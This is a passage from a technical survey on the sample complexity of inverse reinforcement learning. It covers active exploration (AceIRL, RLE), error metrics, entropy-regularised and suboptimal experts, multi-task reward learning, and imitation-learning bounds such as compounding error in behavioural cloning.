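Planning the exploration reduces the number of samples needed when the interesting states are far away. AceIRL needed about 40% fewer transitions than random exploration in Four Paths and half as many in Double Chain. It made no real difference in the grid or the random environments, where an agent soon reaches every state without planning. Greedy exploration did worse than random exploration in Four Paths, and larger batches made it worse still. With 200 episodes per batch, it needed 52,000 transitions in Four Paths, compared with 16,160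 for the full algorithm.

Despite the matching worst-case rates, a simulator still saved a factor of 6 to 10 in the two larger environments.

These numbers record when the learned policy became good, which the experimenters could tell because they knew the true reward. AceIRL isn't given the true reward, and its stopping rule is far more cautious. In Four Paths, 10,780 transitions are about 540 episodes. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the rule can't be satisfied before about 300 million episodes, because no combination can have more visits than there have been episodes, and this limits how small the widths can be. A user who relied on the guarantee would need roughly half a million times as many episodes as the experiment took.

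AceIRL also takes up the expert's time, because it collects an expert action with every transition. At ten seconds per answer, those 10,780 answers would take 30 hours. If the learner knew that the expert was deterministic, it would need only one answer for each of the 41 × 20 = 820 pairs of state and step, which would take under two and a half hours.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses active choice on a larger scale, to pick the environment the expert should act in next. Its bound grows with a dimension $d_U$ instead of the number of candidate environments, so choosing actively helps when there are more candidates than $d_U$. Collecting more demonstrations per round improves the bound only up to a threshold, because the environment limits how much a round can reveal.

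### Exploring before there is a reward

AceIRL's greedy rule comes from reward-free exploration, a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. There, the learner first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward and must compute a policy within ε of optimal for that reward without any more interaction. The guarantee must hold for every reward at once.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced this formulation and gave an algorithm that needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for small ε. Later algorithms reduced $H^5$ to $H^3$. If the rewards come from a fixed list of polynomial size, *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, which saves a factor of S. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free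 Exploration* that the extra S is unavoidable when the rewards are unrestricted. Any algorithm then needs at least on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if the dynamics can vary over time and neither S nor A is tiny compared with the logarithm of the other.

Good exploration has a neat mathematical description, which Ridel and Cohen set out. Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the exploration policy takes action a in state s at step h. Choose the policy that maximises

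$$\sum_{h,s,a}\log d_h(s,a).$$

The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so neglecting any combination is expensive. At the maximum, shifting a little towards another policy π can't increase the sum. Working out the derivative gives

$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h(s,a)}\le HSA\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The left side is the sum in the definition of concentrability, C*, before it is divided by HS. One exploration policy therefore covers every policy, with C* at most A.

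In the three-room building, 12 combinations of room, action and step are reachable. The best exploration policy flips a coin at steps 1 and 3 and moves right with probability 0.6 at step 2, which makes the sum exactly 12 for every policy. With coin flips at every step, the sum was 14 for the policy that always moves right and 10 for the one that always moves left. The difference is small here but much larger in the 20-room corridor, where C* for the expert's route is about 5,200 with coin flips and about 1.05 with the best exploration policy.

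### From exploration to rewards

Zhao and colleagues' online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), uses this fact to turn the online problem into the offline one. To find a good exploration policy without knowing the transitions, it first works forwards through the episode. At each step h, it computes a policy that covers step h well under the model learned so far, runs it for N episodes, and uses the results to estimate where the actions at step h lead. It then uses the finished model to compute one exploration policy for all the steps. It repeatedly plans for a reward that is largest in the places the current mixture of policies visits least often, and adds the resulting policy to the mixture.

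RLE then runs the exploration policy for K episodes with expert feedback. It discards some transitions so that chance in this second stage hardly affects the number kept for each combination, and passes the rest to RLP, the pessimistic offline algorithm.

The rate follows from the coverage inequality. After K episodes, a combination has about $K d_h(s,a)$ samples, so the error in its estimated reward is at most about $H\sqrt{\log N_\Theta/(K d_h(s,a))}$. Here $\log N_\Theta$ is the measure of how rich the set of hypotheses is, which the previous section wrote as log N. Adding up the errors along any policy π and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

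$$\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\,H\sqrt{\frac{\log N_\Theta}{K d_h(s,a)}}\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{\log N_\Theta}{K}}\cdot\sqrt{H}\cdot\sqrt{HSA}.$$

Setting the right side to ε gives $K = H^4SA\log N_\Theta/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is Zhao and colleagues' rate up to logarithmic factors. For all pairs (V, A), the rate is $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and their lower bound is of order $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$.

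The theorem holds only if $\varepsilon\le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. For a small problem with H = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, ε has to be below about $2\times10^{-19}$, when an episode's total reward can be as large as 10. At that accuracy the formula gives about $7\times10^{43}$ episodes. The result therefore describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, and doesn't apply at an accuracy such as ε = 0.1.

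One cause is the number of episodes needed to find the exploration policy. That stage takes NH episodes, with N of order $\sqrt{H^9S^7A^7K}$, and it is the smaller of the two stages only when K exceeds $H^{11}(SA)^7$, or about $10^{22}$ in the example. Ridel and Cohen found a way to explore with far fewer episodes. Earlier methods ran a new learning algorithm for each part of the environment and kept re-estimating the same transitions, whereas theirs makes a single run and reuses its samples. For reward-free exploration, its overhead is about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$ episodes, which is smaller than the main term once ε is below 1/H, or 0.1 in the example. They don't consider IRL, but RLE needs little from its exploration stage beyond good coverage, so the strict condition on ε probably comes from the current proof.

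### Two ways to measure the error

AceIRL and RLE have the same rate after the correction, but they guarantee different things. AceIRL returns an estimated reward and an estimated environment. Its error is the value that the best policy for that pair loses in the real environment under the closest true feasible reward. The metric also checks the reverse direction. For RLE, Zhao and colleagues instead compare the true and estimated rewards for each hypothesis (V, A), as in the offline setting, but along every policy.

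They prove that AceIRL's metric gives a distance of 0 whenever the two problems have the same expert policy, however different the transitions are. In their example, every action leads to state 1, but the learner estimates that every action leads to state 2. AceIRL's metric still gives a distance of 0, while theirs gives at least 1.

The metrics disagree in that example, but the wrong reward never leads to a wrong decision because all actions have the same effect. A wrong reward can do harm in the two-room building if we let the door work every time. Suppose the learner has the effects of moving left and right swapped, so it believes that moving right keeps the robot in room 1. It sees the expert move right and concludes that the expert wants to stay in room 1. A planner that uses the same mistaken model will also move right, which takes the robot to the charger. The two mistakes cancel,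 and the error under AceIRL's metric is zero. But if someone later corrects the model and keeps the reward, the robot will move left and stay away from the charger.

AceIRL's metric is therefore reasonable for a user who will plan only with the estimated environment that came with the reward. It isn't a good measure of whether the learner has found out what the expert wants, which is usually the reason for learning a reward. Zhao and colleagues' metric is safer, and they prove that RLE also achieves a small error in AceIRL's metric at the same rate. But their metric can be too strict. They show that for some ways of comparing individual rewards, two problems can have identical sets of rewards while the rewards for matching hypotheses differ by at least 1/2. A user who needs only the set would gain nothing practical from the extra precision.

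### Is inverse reinforcement learning harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

The table compares the rates in episodes for time-varying dynamics, with ε measured in value and constants and logarithms left out. The numbers in brackets are for S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1. Multiplying the rates and the numbers in brackets by H converts them to transitions.

| What the learner must produce | Enough | Necessary |
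|---|---|---|
| A good policy for one known reward | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ (320 million) | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ (320 million) |
| A good policy for any reward | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ (32 billion) | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ (32 billion) |
| The feasible reward for one hypothesis (V, A) | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ (6.4 billion) | |
| The feasible rewards for all hypotheses | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ (640 billion) | $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ (1.3 billion) |

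The last two rows use RLE's rates. RLE's theorem doesn't cover an ε as large as 0.1, so those figures only show how the formulas compare.

For a single hypothesis about what the expert values, IRL needs at most about H times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. For all hypotheses at once, Zhao and colleagues' lower bound shows that it needs at least min{S, A} times as many, a factor of only 4 in the example.

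The true factor is probably closer to S, because the task is so similar to reward-free exploration. Suppose a learner estimates the transitions and puts them into the reward formula. For any policy π and any reward, let $\hat V^\pi$ be the value of π in the estimated environment. Its error at the start state is

$$\hat V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^\pi(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h}\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p_h(s'|s_h,a_h)-p_h(s'|s_h,a_h)\big)\hat V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\Big].$$

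The right side is also the difference in value between the estimated and true feasible rewards for the hypothesis $V=\hat V^\pi$ with no penalties. So if Zhao and colleagues' metric is at most ε for all hypotheses, the learner can predict the value of every policy under every reward to within ε, and a policy planned with its model is within 2ε of optimal. The learner has then solved reward-free exploration, so Ridel and Cohen's lower bound of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ applies. For learners of this kind, the upper and lower bounds differ by only a factor of H.

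The learner needs more samples than in ordinary reinforcement learning because it must prepare for every possible V. The expert can do little to reduce this number, since the expert's actions affect only the penalty term in the reward formula, and the learner uses most of its samples to learn the transitions.

IRL might be the easier problem by AceIRL's standard. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that with a perfectly rational expert, seeing each state once is enough to determine the optimal policy. If the expert is deterministic, a learner that has seen each state once at every step has zero error in AceIRL's metric, even if its transition estimates are poor. The learner still has to reach the states that matter, but it doesn't need the $1/\varepsilon^2$ repetitions that accurate transition probabilities require. Lindner and colleagues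 left open the lower bound for their standard.

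## How much do assumptions about the expert change the rates?

Most of the sample complexities so far assume an expert who always acts optimally. Such an expert's actions show which option is better, but not by how much. An expert who sometimes picks the worse option, but does so less often when it is much worse, reveals more. The learner can then work out the size of the difference from how often the expert picks each option.

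### One decision, two kinds of expert

In a problem with one state, one step and two actions, a and b, let Δ be the reward for a minus the reward for b. If an optimal expert always plays a, the learner can conclude only that Δ ≥ 0, however long it watches.

Theorists call an expert with a bonus for randomness, like the one in Kang's lecture note, entropy-regularised. The bonus is a constant β (the temperature) times the entropy of the action probabilities, so an expert who plays a with probability p maximises

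$$p\,\Delta-\beta\big[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

With Δ = 1 and β = 1, the expert chooses action a about 73% of the time. A learner who sees a chosen 73 times out of 100 can estimate Δ as log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, with a standard error of $\beta/\sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 0.23$.

The same data can imply very different values of Δ under the two models. Suppose the expert plays a 99 times and b once. The single b implies Δ = 0 if the expert is optimal, but the estimate is Δ ≈ 4.6β if the expert is entropy-regularised.

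Some randomness helps the learner, but the best amount is in the middle. For Δ = 1, the standard-error formula gives the following:

| Temperature β | How often the expert plays a | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 510 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 240 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

At β = 10 the expert almost ignores the reward. At β = 0.1 the expert plays b about once in 22,000 choices and is hard to tell apart from an optimal expert.

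Estimating the difference Δ also requires the temperature β, because the data determine only the ratio Δ/β. If the true temperature is 2 and the learner uses 1, every estimated difference will be half its real size.

With several steps, the formula becomes $\beta\log\pi_h(a|s)=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$, where the values include future entropy bonuses. The action probabilities therefore determine every advantage, but they can't be used to distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

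### Where the fast rate comes from

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of expert in episodes of H steps. The learner knows the environment and has n whole episodes from the expert. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with an unknown weight vector θ, and the learner picks the θ that minimises

$$\hat L(\theta)=J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi.$$

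Here $J^\star(\theta)$ is the highest value any policy can reach under θ, including the entropy bonus, and $\hat\phi$ is the expert's average feature total per episode. The learner searches for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy.

The error here is the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole episodes and the learned policy's. If some θ explains the expert exactly and every move has only one possible result, then for large enough n the divergence is at most of order d log(1/δ)/n, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n². If no θ explains the expert exactly, the bound also includes a multiple of the smallest divergence that any θ achieves. Earlier results for this kind of method had an error of order $H^2/\sqrt n$.

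The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss, which has its minimum near the true θ. Sampling error in $\hat\phi$ shifts this minimum by a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$. Near the minimum, the loss changes with the square of the distance, so the shift changes the loss by only order 1/n. At a finite n, this argument also requires that the curvature not fall close to zero between the true θ and the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature can change only at a limited relative rate, a property called pseudo-self-concordance. For an optimal expert, with β = 0, $J^\star$ is piecewise linear, so the argument fails.

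The fast rate applies to the KL divergence and the squared error in θ, not to the error in the reward. In the one-state example with β = 1 and n = 100, the average divergence is about 1/(2n) = 0.005, but the typical error in Δ is 0.23, and halving it takes four times as many choices. Learning the reward to within ε still takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations.

The value of the learned policy behaves similarly. In the example, the policy loses about 0.005 when the score includes the entropy bonus. Its expected reward alone is typically off by 0.04, up or down, but the change in the entropy bonus cancels nearly all of that error. The fast rate therefore depends partly on scoring the learner by the expert's regularised objective.

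The theorem's two main conditions are that every change in θ alters the expert's behaviour at least a little and that n exceeds a threshold, which grows as the curvature shrinks. For the one-state problem, the threshold is about log(1/δ)/(p(1−p)), leaving out a constant. With δ = 0.05, that is 15 choices at β = 1 and 66,000 at β = 0.1. As the temperature falls, the threshold grows like one over the probability of the rarer action, as the number of queries did for an optimal expert who randomises.

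No method can reduce the squared error in θ, measured relative to the curvature, below order βd/n, so the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors when each move has only one possible result. When moves have random results, the upper bound can be larger than this limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close the gap, but its objective isn't convex in general in that case. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast enough to run.

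The fast rate comes from assuming that a smooth probability model with d parameters fits the expert, not from IRL itself. Foster and colleagues (2024) obtained the same d/n rate for behavioural cloning under this assumption, with a policy whose log-probabilities depend on d features. The number of states drops out because d replaces it and because the learner already knows the transitions. In the bounds for an optimal expert, estimating the transitions takes most of the samples.

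### Recovering a reward without features

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, don't assume a list of reward features. Their data are one long run of N single transitions in a discounted problem, and their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood.
2. Multiply its log-probabilities by β to get one reward that fits.
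3. Add the shaping term that makes the average squared reward as small as possible, weighting each state and action by how often the expert uses it.

With β = Δ = 1 in the one-state example, the log-probabilities are −0.31 for a and −1.31 for b. In a discounted version of the problem, shaping adds the same constant to both, and the third step gives 0.27 for a and −0.73 for b. The true rewards might be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that the method estimates one of the many rewards that fit, chosen by convention. That reward may not suit a new environment.

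Their bound on the squared error is of order $\beta^2D\tau_{\text{mix}}/N$, up to logarithmic factors, if the set of candidate policies includes the expert's. $D$ measures the richness of that set, and $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current state. The theorem requires every candidate policy to give each action at least some minimum probability, but this minimum affects the bound only through its logarithm.

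That result differs from the table, where a rare action made learning very slow, because the two calculations measure error differently. Belomestny and colleagues weight errors by how often the expert takes each action, so a badly wrong reward for an action taken once in 22,000 choices adds little to the total. The same error could matter a great deal in a new environment where the usual action is no longer available.

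The rate gets much worse if the only assumption is that the expert's Q-values vary smoothly with a continuous state. The squared error shrinks like $N^{-2\kappa/(m+2\kappa)}$, where m is the number of dimensions of the state and κ measures the smoothness. With m = 8 and κ = 1, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. A lower bound has the same dependence on N, up to logarithmic factors, so no method can avoid the slow rate for this class of problems.

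These results assume that the learner can carry out the third step exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run visit frequencies. If the learner has to estimate them, the bound includes three additional errors.

### Pooling many experts

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) considers M agents who share an environment but want different things, such as commuters on the same rail network. A commuter who never uses a line reveals little about how they would behave on it, but other commuters do use it and may resemble this one in other ways.

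To use the resemblance, Tran and colleagues assume that every agent's choice probabilities come from the same k underlying patterns, mixed in different proportions. For each agent, state and action, the table of log-odds relative to a fixed reference action then has rank at most k. From n single observations of an agent's choice, the total error in the table (the square root of the sum of squared errors) is at most of order

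$$\frac{1}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\nu}{n}\log\frac{M+SA}{\delta}}.$$

Here ν is roughly the largest share of the data that comes from any one agent or any one state, and $c_0$ measures coverage. An agent does not have to visit every state, but the agents who do visit a state must together display all k patterns.

If all M agents visit all S states equally often, the bound implies that reaching a fixed average accuracy takes a number of observations proportional to k times the larger of M and S. Estimating each agent separately takes a number proportional to M × S. With 128 agents, 100 states and k = 4, the bound gives about 500 observations, compared with 12,800 for separate estimation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

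The low rank doesn't resolve the shaping ambiguity. Tran and colleagues assume that they know the value of a weighted average of the rewards in each state, with known weights. This generalizes the economists' assumption that the reward of one action is known. Their guarantee for new environments depends on this assumption, and it bounds the loss only by order $1/\sqrt n$. The true rate is probably 1/n, since their score includes the entropy bonus and the flat-bottomed-bowl argument should therefore apply.

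In simulated tasks with 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, the correlation between the true rewards and those the method recovered for states the agent had never visited was 0.53 for navigation, 0.88 for driving and 0.78 for recommendation. GenPQR, which fits each agent separately, reached 0.39, 0.74 and 0.18, and took 4 to 13 times as long. In every task the agents' preferences varied along only four hidden dimensions, which suits a method that looks for a few shared patterns. It remains untested whether preferences in real populations vary along so few dimensions.

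The speed comes from a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. The exact calculation can require solving one planning-like problem per agent, while the shortcut solves one per pattern and mixes the results. When Tran and colleagues compared the two directly, the shortcut had little or no effect on the recovered rewards.

### Does it help to choose where the expert acts?

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, the learner can try to ask for the most informative ones. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes and colleagues (2009) let the learner choose the states in which the expert acts. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner choose whole tasks, and proved that it can identify the reward if the expert reveals a complete policy for each task.

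The 2026 paper works with actual demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert whose reward is linear in known features. The learner has a finite list of environments with known transitions and proceeds in two phases:

1. Warm-up: cycle through the list, collecting demonstrations in each environment, until the estimate of θ is reliable.
2. Active phase: for each environment P, compute a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to each possible change in the reward. Compare it with $\mathcal{H}_k$, the sum of these matrices over the k rounds so far, by computing the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\mathcal{H}_P\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}$. Ask for a demonstration where this number is largest, update θ, and repeat.

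The eigenvalue is large when the expert's behaviour in P depends on some aspect of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. An error in that aspect would also cause the most loss in P, so the learner can use the eigenvalue both to choose where to ask for the next demonstration and to bound its loss if it doesn't ask there.

By the transfer theorem, the loss in the worst environment on the list after n demonstrations in total is at most of order $d_\star d_U/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is at least $\beta d_U$. An environment that isn't on the list has an extra loss from aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce it. The loss includes the entropy bonus, so the 1/n again comes from a score that is flat near its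 maximum.

The theorem requires a long warm-up and applies only if the warm-up uses at most half of the demonstrations. With ten-step episodes, ten identifiable aspects of the reward, feature vectors of length at most 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, meeting this condition takes at least 20 million demonstrations. This minimum holds whichever environments are on the list, because each demonstration can add only a limited amount of information.

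The experiments used 100 demonstrations. In one of them, each list contained ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the researchers tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The environments in the "evenly diverse" lists all differed from one another by about the same amount, while the "unevenly diverse" lists mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments.

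| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up of about 33 rounds | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier active method (environment design) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one fixed environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly diverse lists, most of the benefit came from using several environments, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. Choosing well helped when some environments gave the same information as others. The versions without a warm-up did best, so the warm-up that the proof requires hurt performance in practice.

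The second experiment used lists of 100 mazes, each with 49 states, random walls and three goals worth different amounts. It again compared active choice with cycling, at one demonstration per round. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100, and the version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. This comparison favors active choice, because cycling needs all 100 demonstrations to visit each maze once.

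The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert who can't reach a goal moves at random, which shows that the reward is the same everywhere they can go. An optimal expert would be indifferent and might do anything, so the same demonstration would show much less. The saving therefore depends on the model of the expert as well as on the choice of maze. The researchers prove that if the model is wrong, for example in its value of β, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

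### Learning from worse experts

The learner can also infer the size of a reward difference from a second expert who is known to be almost as good as the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani et al., 2024) assumes one optimal expert and several others. For each of the others, the learner knows an upper bound ξ on how far that expert's value falls below the optimal expert's from any state.

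Suppose that in the one-state example the optimal expert plays a, while a second expert always plays b and loses at most ξ = 0.2. The learner knows that 0 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.2. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal expert alone rules out half of all possible pairs of rewards, and the second expert cuts the remaining share from 50% to 18%. A second expert who also plays a would add no information. A second expert is most useful when it behaves very differently from the optimal expert but does nearly as well.

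The smaller set takes more data to estimate. For an optimal expert, only which actions they play matters, but for a suboptimal expert the frequencies matter too. If the second expert plays b with probability q, the constraint is qΔ ≤ ξ, so the upper limit on Δ is ξ/q. After n observed choices, the error in a small q is about $\sqrt{q/n}$, which shifts the limit by about $(\xi/q)/\sqrt{qn}$. Keeping this shift below ε takes

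$$n\approx\frac{(\xi/q)^2}{q\,\varepsilon^2}$$

choices. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for ξ/q < 1, multiplied by S log(1/δ), with the smallest probability of any action the suboptimal experts play in the role of q.

With S = 100, q = 0.1, ξ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, each suboptimal expert must give about 115,000 answers by the formula, ignoring constants. An optimal expert known to be deterministic needs to give only 100. Learning the transitions takes far more samples in both cases (about 1.7 billion by the corresponding formula, with 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95), but only the answers take the experts' time.

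*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* doesn't assume that the expert is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ξ on how far they fall short of optimal, and the learner keeps the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. The researchers prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, provided the limits are correct. They also bound how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average ξ. Another doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal, but it requires demonstrators whose declared limits are almost exactly right and who together expose every seriously wrong reward. These theorems assume that the learner knows exactly how often each demonstrator visits each state and action, so they don't establish how many demonstrations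 are enough.

Dropping the optimal expert also creates a problem that these bounds don't show. Unless at least one demonstrator has ξ = 0, every behaviour that is optimal under some reward is also optimal under a reward in the set. This is because the differences between the entries of any reward, however wrong, can be shrunk until no policy can lose more than the smallest ξ. Every demonstrator then stays within their limit, but the best policy is the same as before. If all the limits are 0.1 in the one-state example, the rewards 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b pass the test, and so does the reverse. The bounds can still be small because the optimal policy loses little when all the differences are small.

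The rule for picking one reward from the set therefore matters a lot. The method picks the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy that the user believes is much worse. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew a different shortcut and declared ξ = 0.1. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while the loss for a standard maximum-entropy method stayed near 0.55. The new method used both the declared limits and the selection rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

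A test with a small language model shows why the maximum-entropy method struggles. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools, and each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the new method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32% over one to five demonstrators, which is worse than guessing. It treats frequent actions as good, and for each tool, four of the five demonstrators made wrong calls. Systematic human errors could mislead it in the same way.

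## How many demonstrations does it take to match the expert?

In the three-room building, one episode is enough to copy the expert. The learner observes a move right in each room, repeats those moves, and earns exactly what the expert earns under any reward. However, no number of such episodes would determine the feasible set. A learner that only has to match the expert can skip most of the estimation needed to recover that set.

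In this section, the learner must find a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the expert's, without ever seeing the true reward. We count demonstrations in whole episodes and write N for the number the expert provides. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, except in the discounted problem below.

### Matching features instead of rewards

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The problem is discounted, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of its features φ:

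$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

With weights w, the value of π is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi^E)|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^E)\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every allowed w at once, so the learner doesn't need to know the true w. The expert doesn't need to be optimal either.

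The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over demonstrations. It then uses its knowledge of the environment to find a mixture of policies that matches them, which takes computation but no further demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of demonstrations that keeps the error in each feature below $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$, and so keeps the combined error below ε/2:

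$$N\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The other ε/2 allows for imperfect matching.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, which they divided into 64 regions with one feature each. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can be at most 100. The formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within 10 of the expert with δ = 0.05. In the experiments, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert.

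Part of that gap comes from the proof. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the loss can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. If the learner picks the policy that minimizes this largest error, the bound has no factor of k outside the logarithm, and the requirement falls to about 1,600 demonstrations.

The learned weights can still be wrong. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the weights for those lanes behind the chosen policy were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The policy still spent 60.4% of its time in the right lane, compared with the driver's 59.8%, and almost never crashed. The guarantee also depends on the features. If they leave out part of the true reward, the learner can lose an amount proportional to the size of that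 part.

### Why one mistake can cost the rest of the episode

Behavioural cloning trains a classifier, with each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label. It needs neither features nor a model of the environment.

The difficulty is that the learner's own actions decide which states it reaches. A cloned driver who drifts towards the verge may face a view that no careful driver ever produced, and the demonstrations don't show how to recover. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability q at each step and earns nothing afterwards. Its expected loss is

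$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-q)^h\big)\approx\frac{qH^2}{2}$$

when qH is small. With q = 0.001 and H = 100, the loss is 4.9 points out of 100. With H = 200 it is 18.8, almost four times as much. If each mistake cost only one point, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2. Researchers call this growth compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that cloning can suffer it.

Their result takes the error rate q as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how q depends on the number of demonstrations. In the tabular case with a deterministic expert, a cloning learner can only go wrong in a state that the demonstrations never showed at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from N episodes with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it contributes $p(1-p)^N$ to the error rate. That product is never more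 than about 0.37/N. A common state is almost certainly in the data, and a very rare one hardly matters. Adding up S states gives an error rate of order S/N and an expected loss of order

$$\frac{SH^2}{N}.$$

Cloning therefore needs on the order of $SH^2/\varepsilon$ episodes, regardless of the number of actions. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of episodes cloning needs, but quadruples the number feature matching needs.

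### An environment in which every learner fails

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on $SH^2/N$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their hard environment has one common state, S − 2 rare states and one bad state. The expert's action earns 1 point, and the next state is then drawn at random, with probability 1/(N + 1) for each rare state and the remaining probability for the common state. Any other action leads to the bad state, where the learner stays and earns nothing until the episode ends.

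At each step, about 37% of the rare states are missing from the data. The expert's action at one step is unrelated to their action at any other, so the data doesn't help the learner choose an action in a missing state. The learner has to guess, and with A actions it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/A.

With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps per episode and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's expected loss is about 0.56 points per episode. As long as it has taken only correct actions, the learner has a 0.36% chance at each step of meeting a state that no demonstration visited at that step, and a 0.27% chance of ending up in the bad state. Doubling H raises the expected loss to about 2.1 points.

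The construction depends on N, because its rare states are just rare enough that many of them don't appear in N demonstrations. In this environment, doubling the demonstrations would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.7, instead of the factor of 2 implied by the $1/N$ rate. In any fixed tabular environment, the loss eventually falls exponentially, once the learner has probably seen every state the expert visits. The $1/N$ rate describes the worst environment for each N separately.

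Letting the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches doesn't help here. Any departure from the expert's action leads to the bad state, where there is nothing left to learn. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert, which yields the same kind of data as before. This means that interactive methods such as DAgger, which query the expert in this way, have no worst-case advantage.

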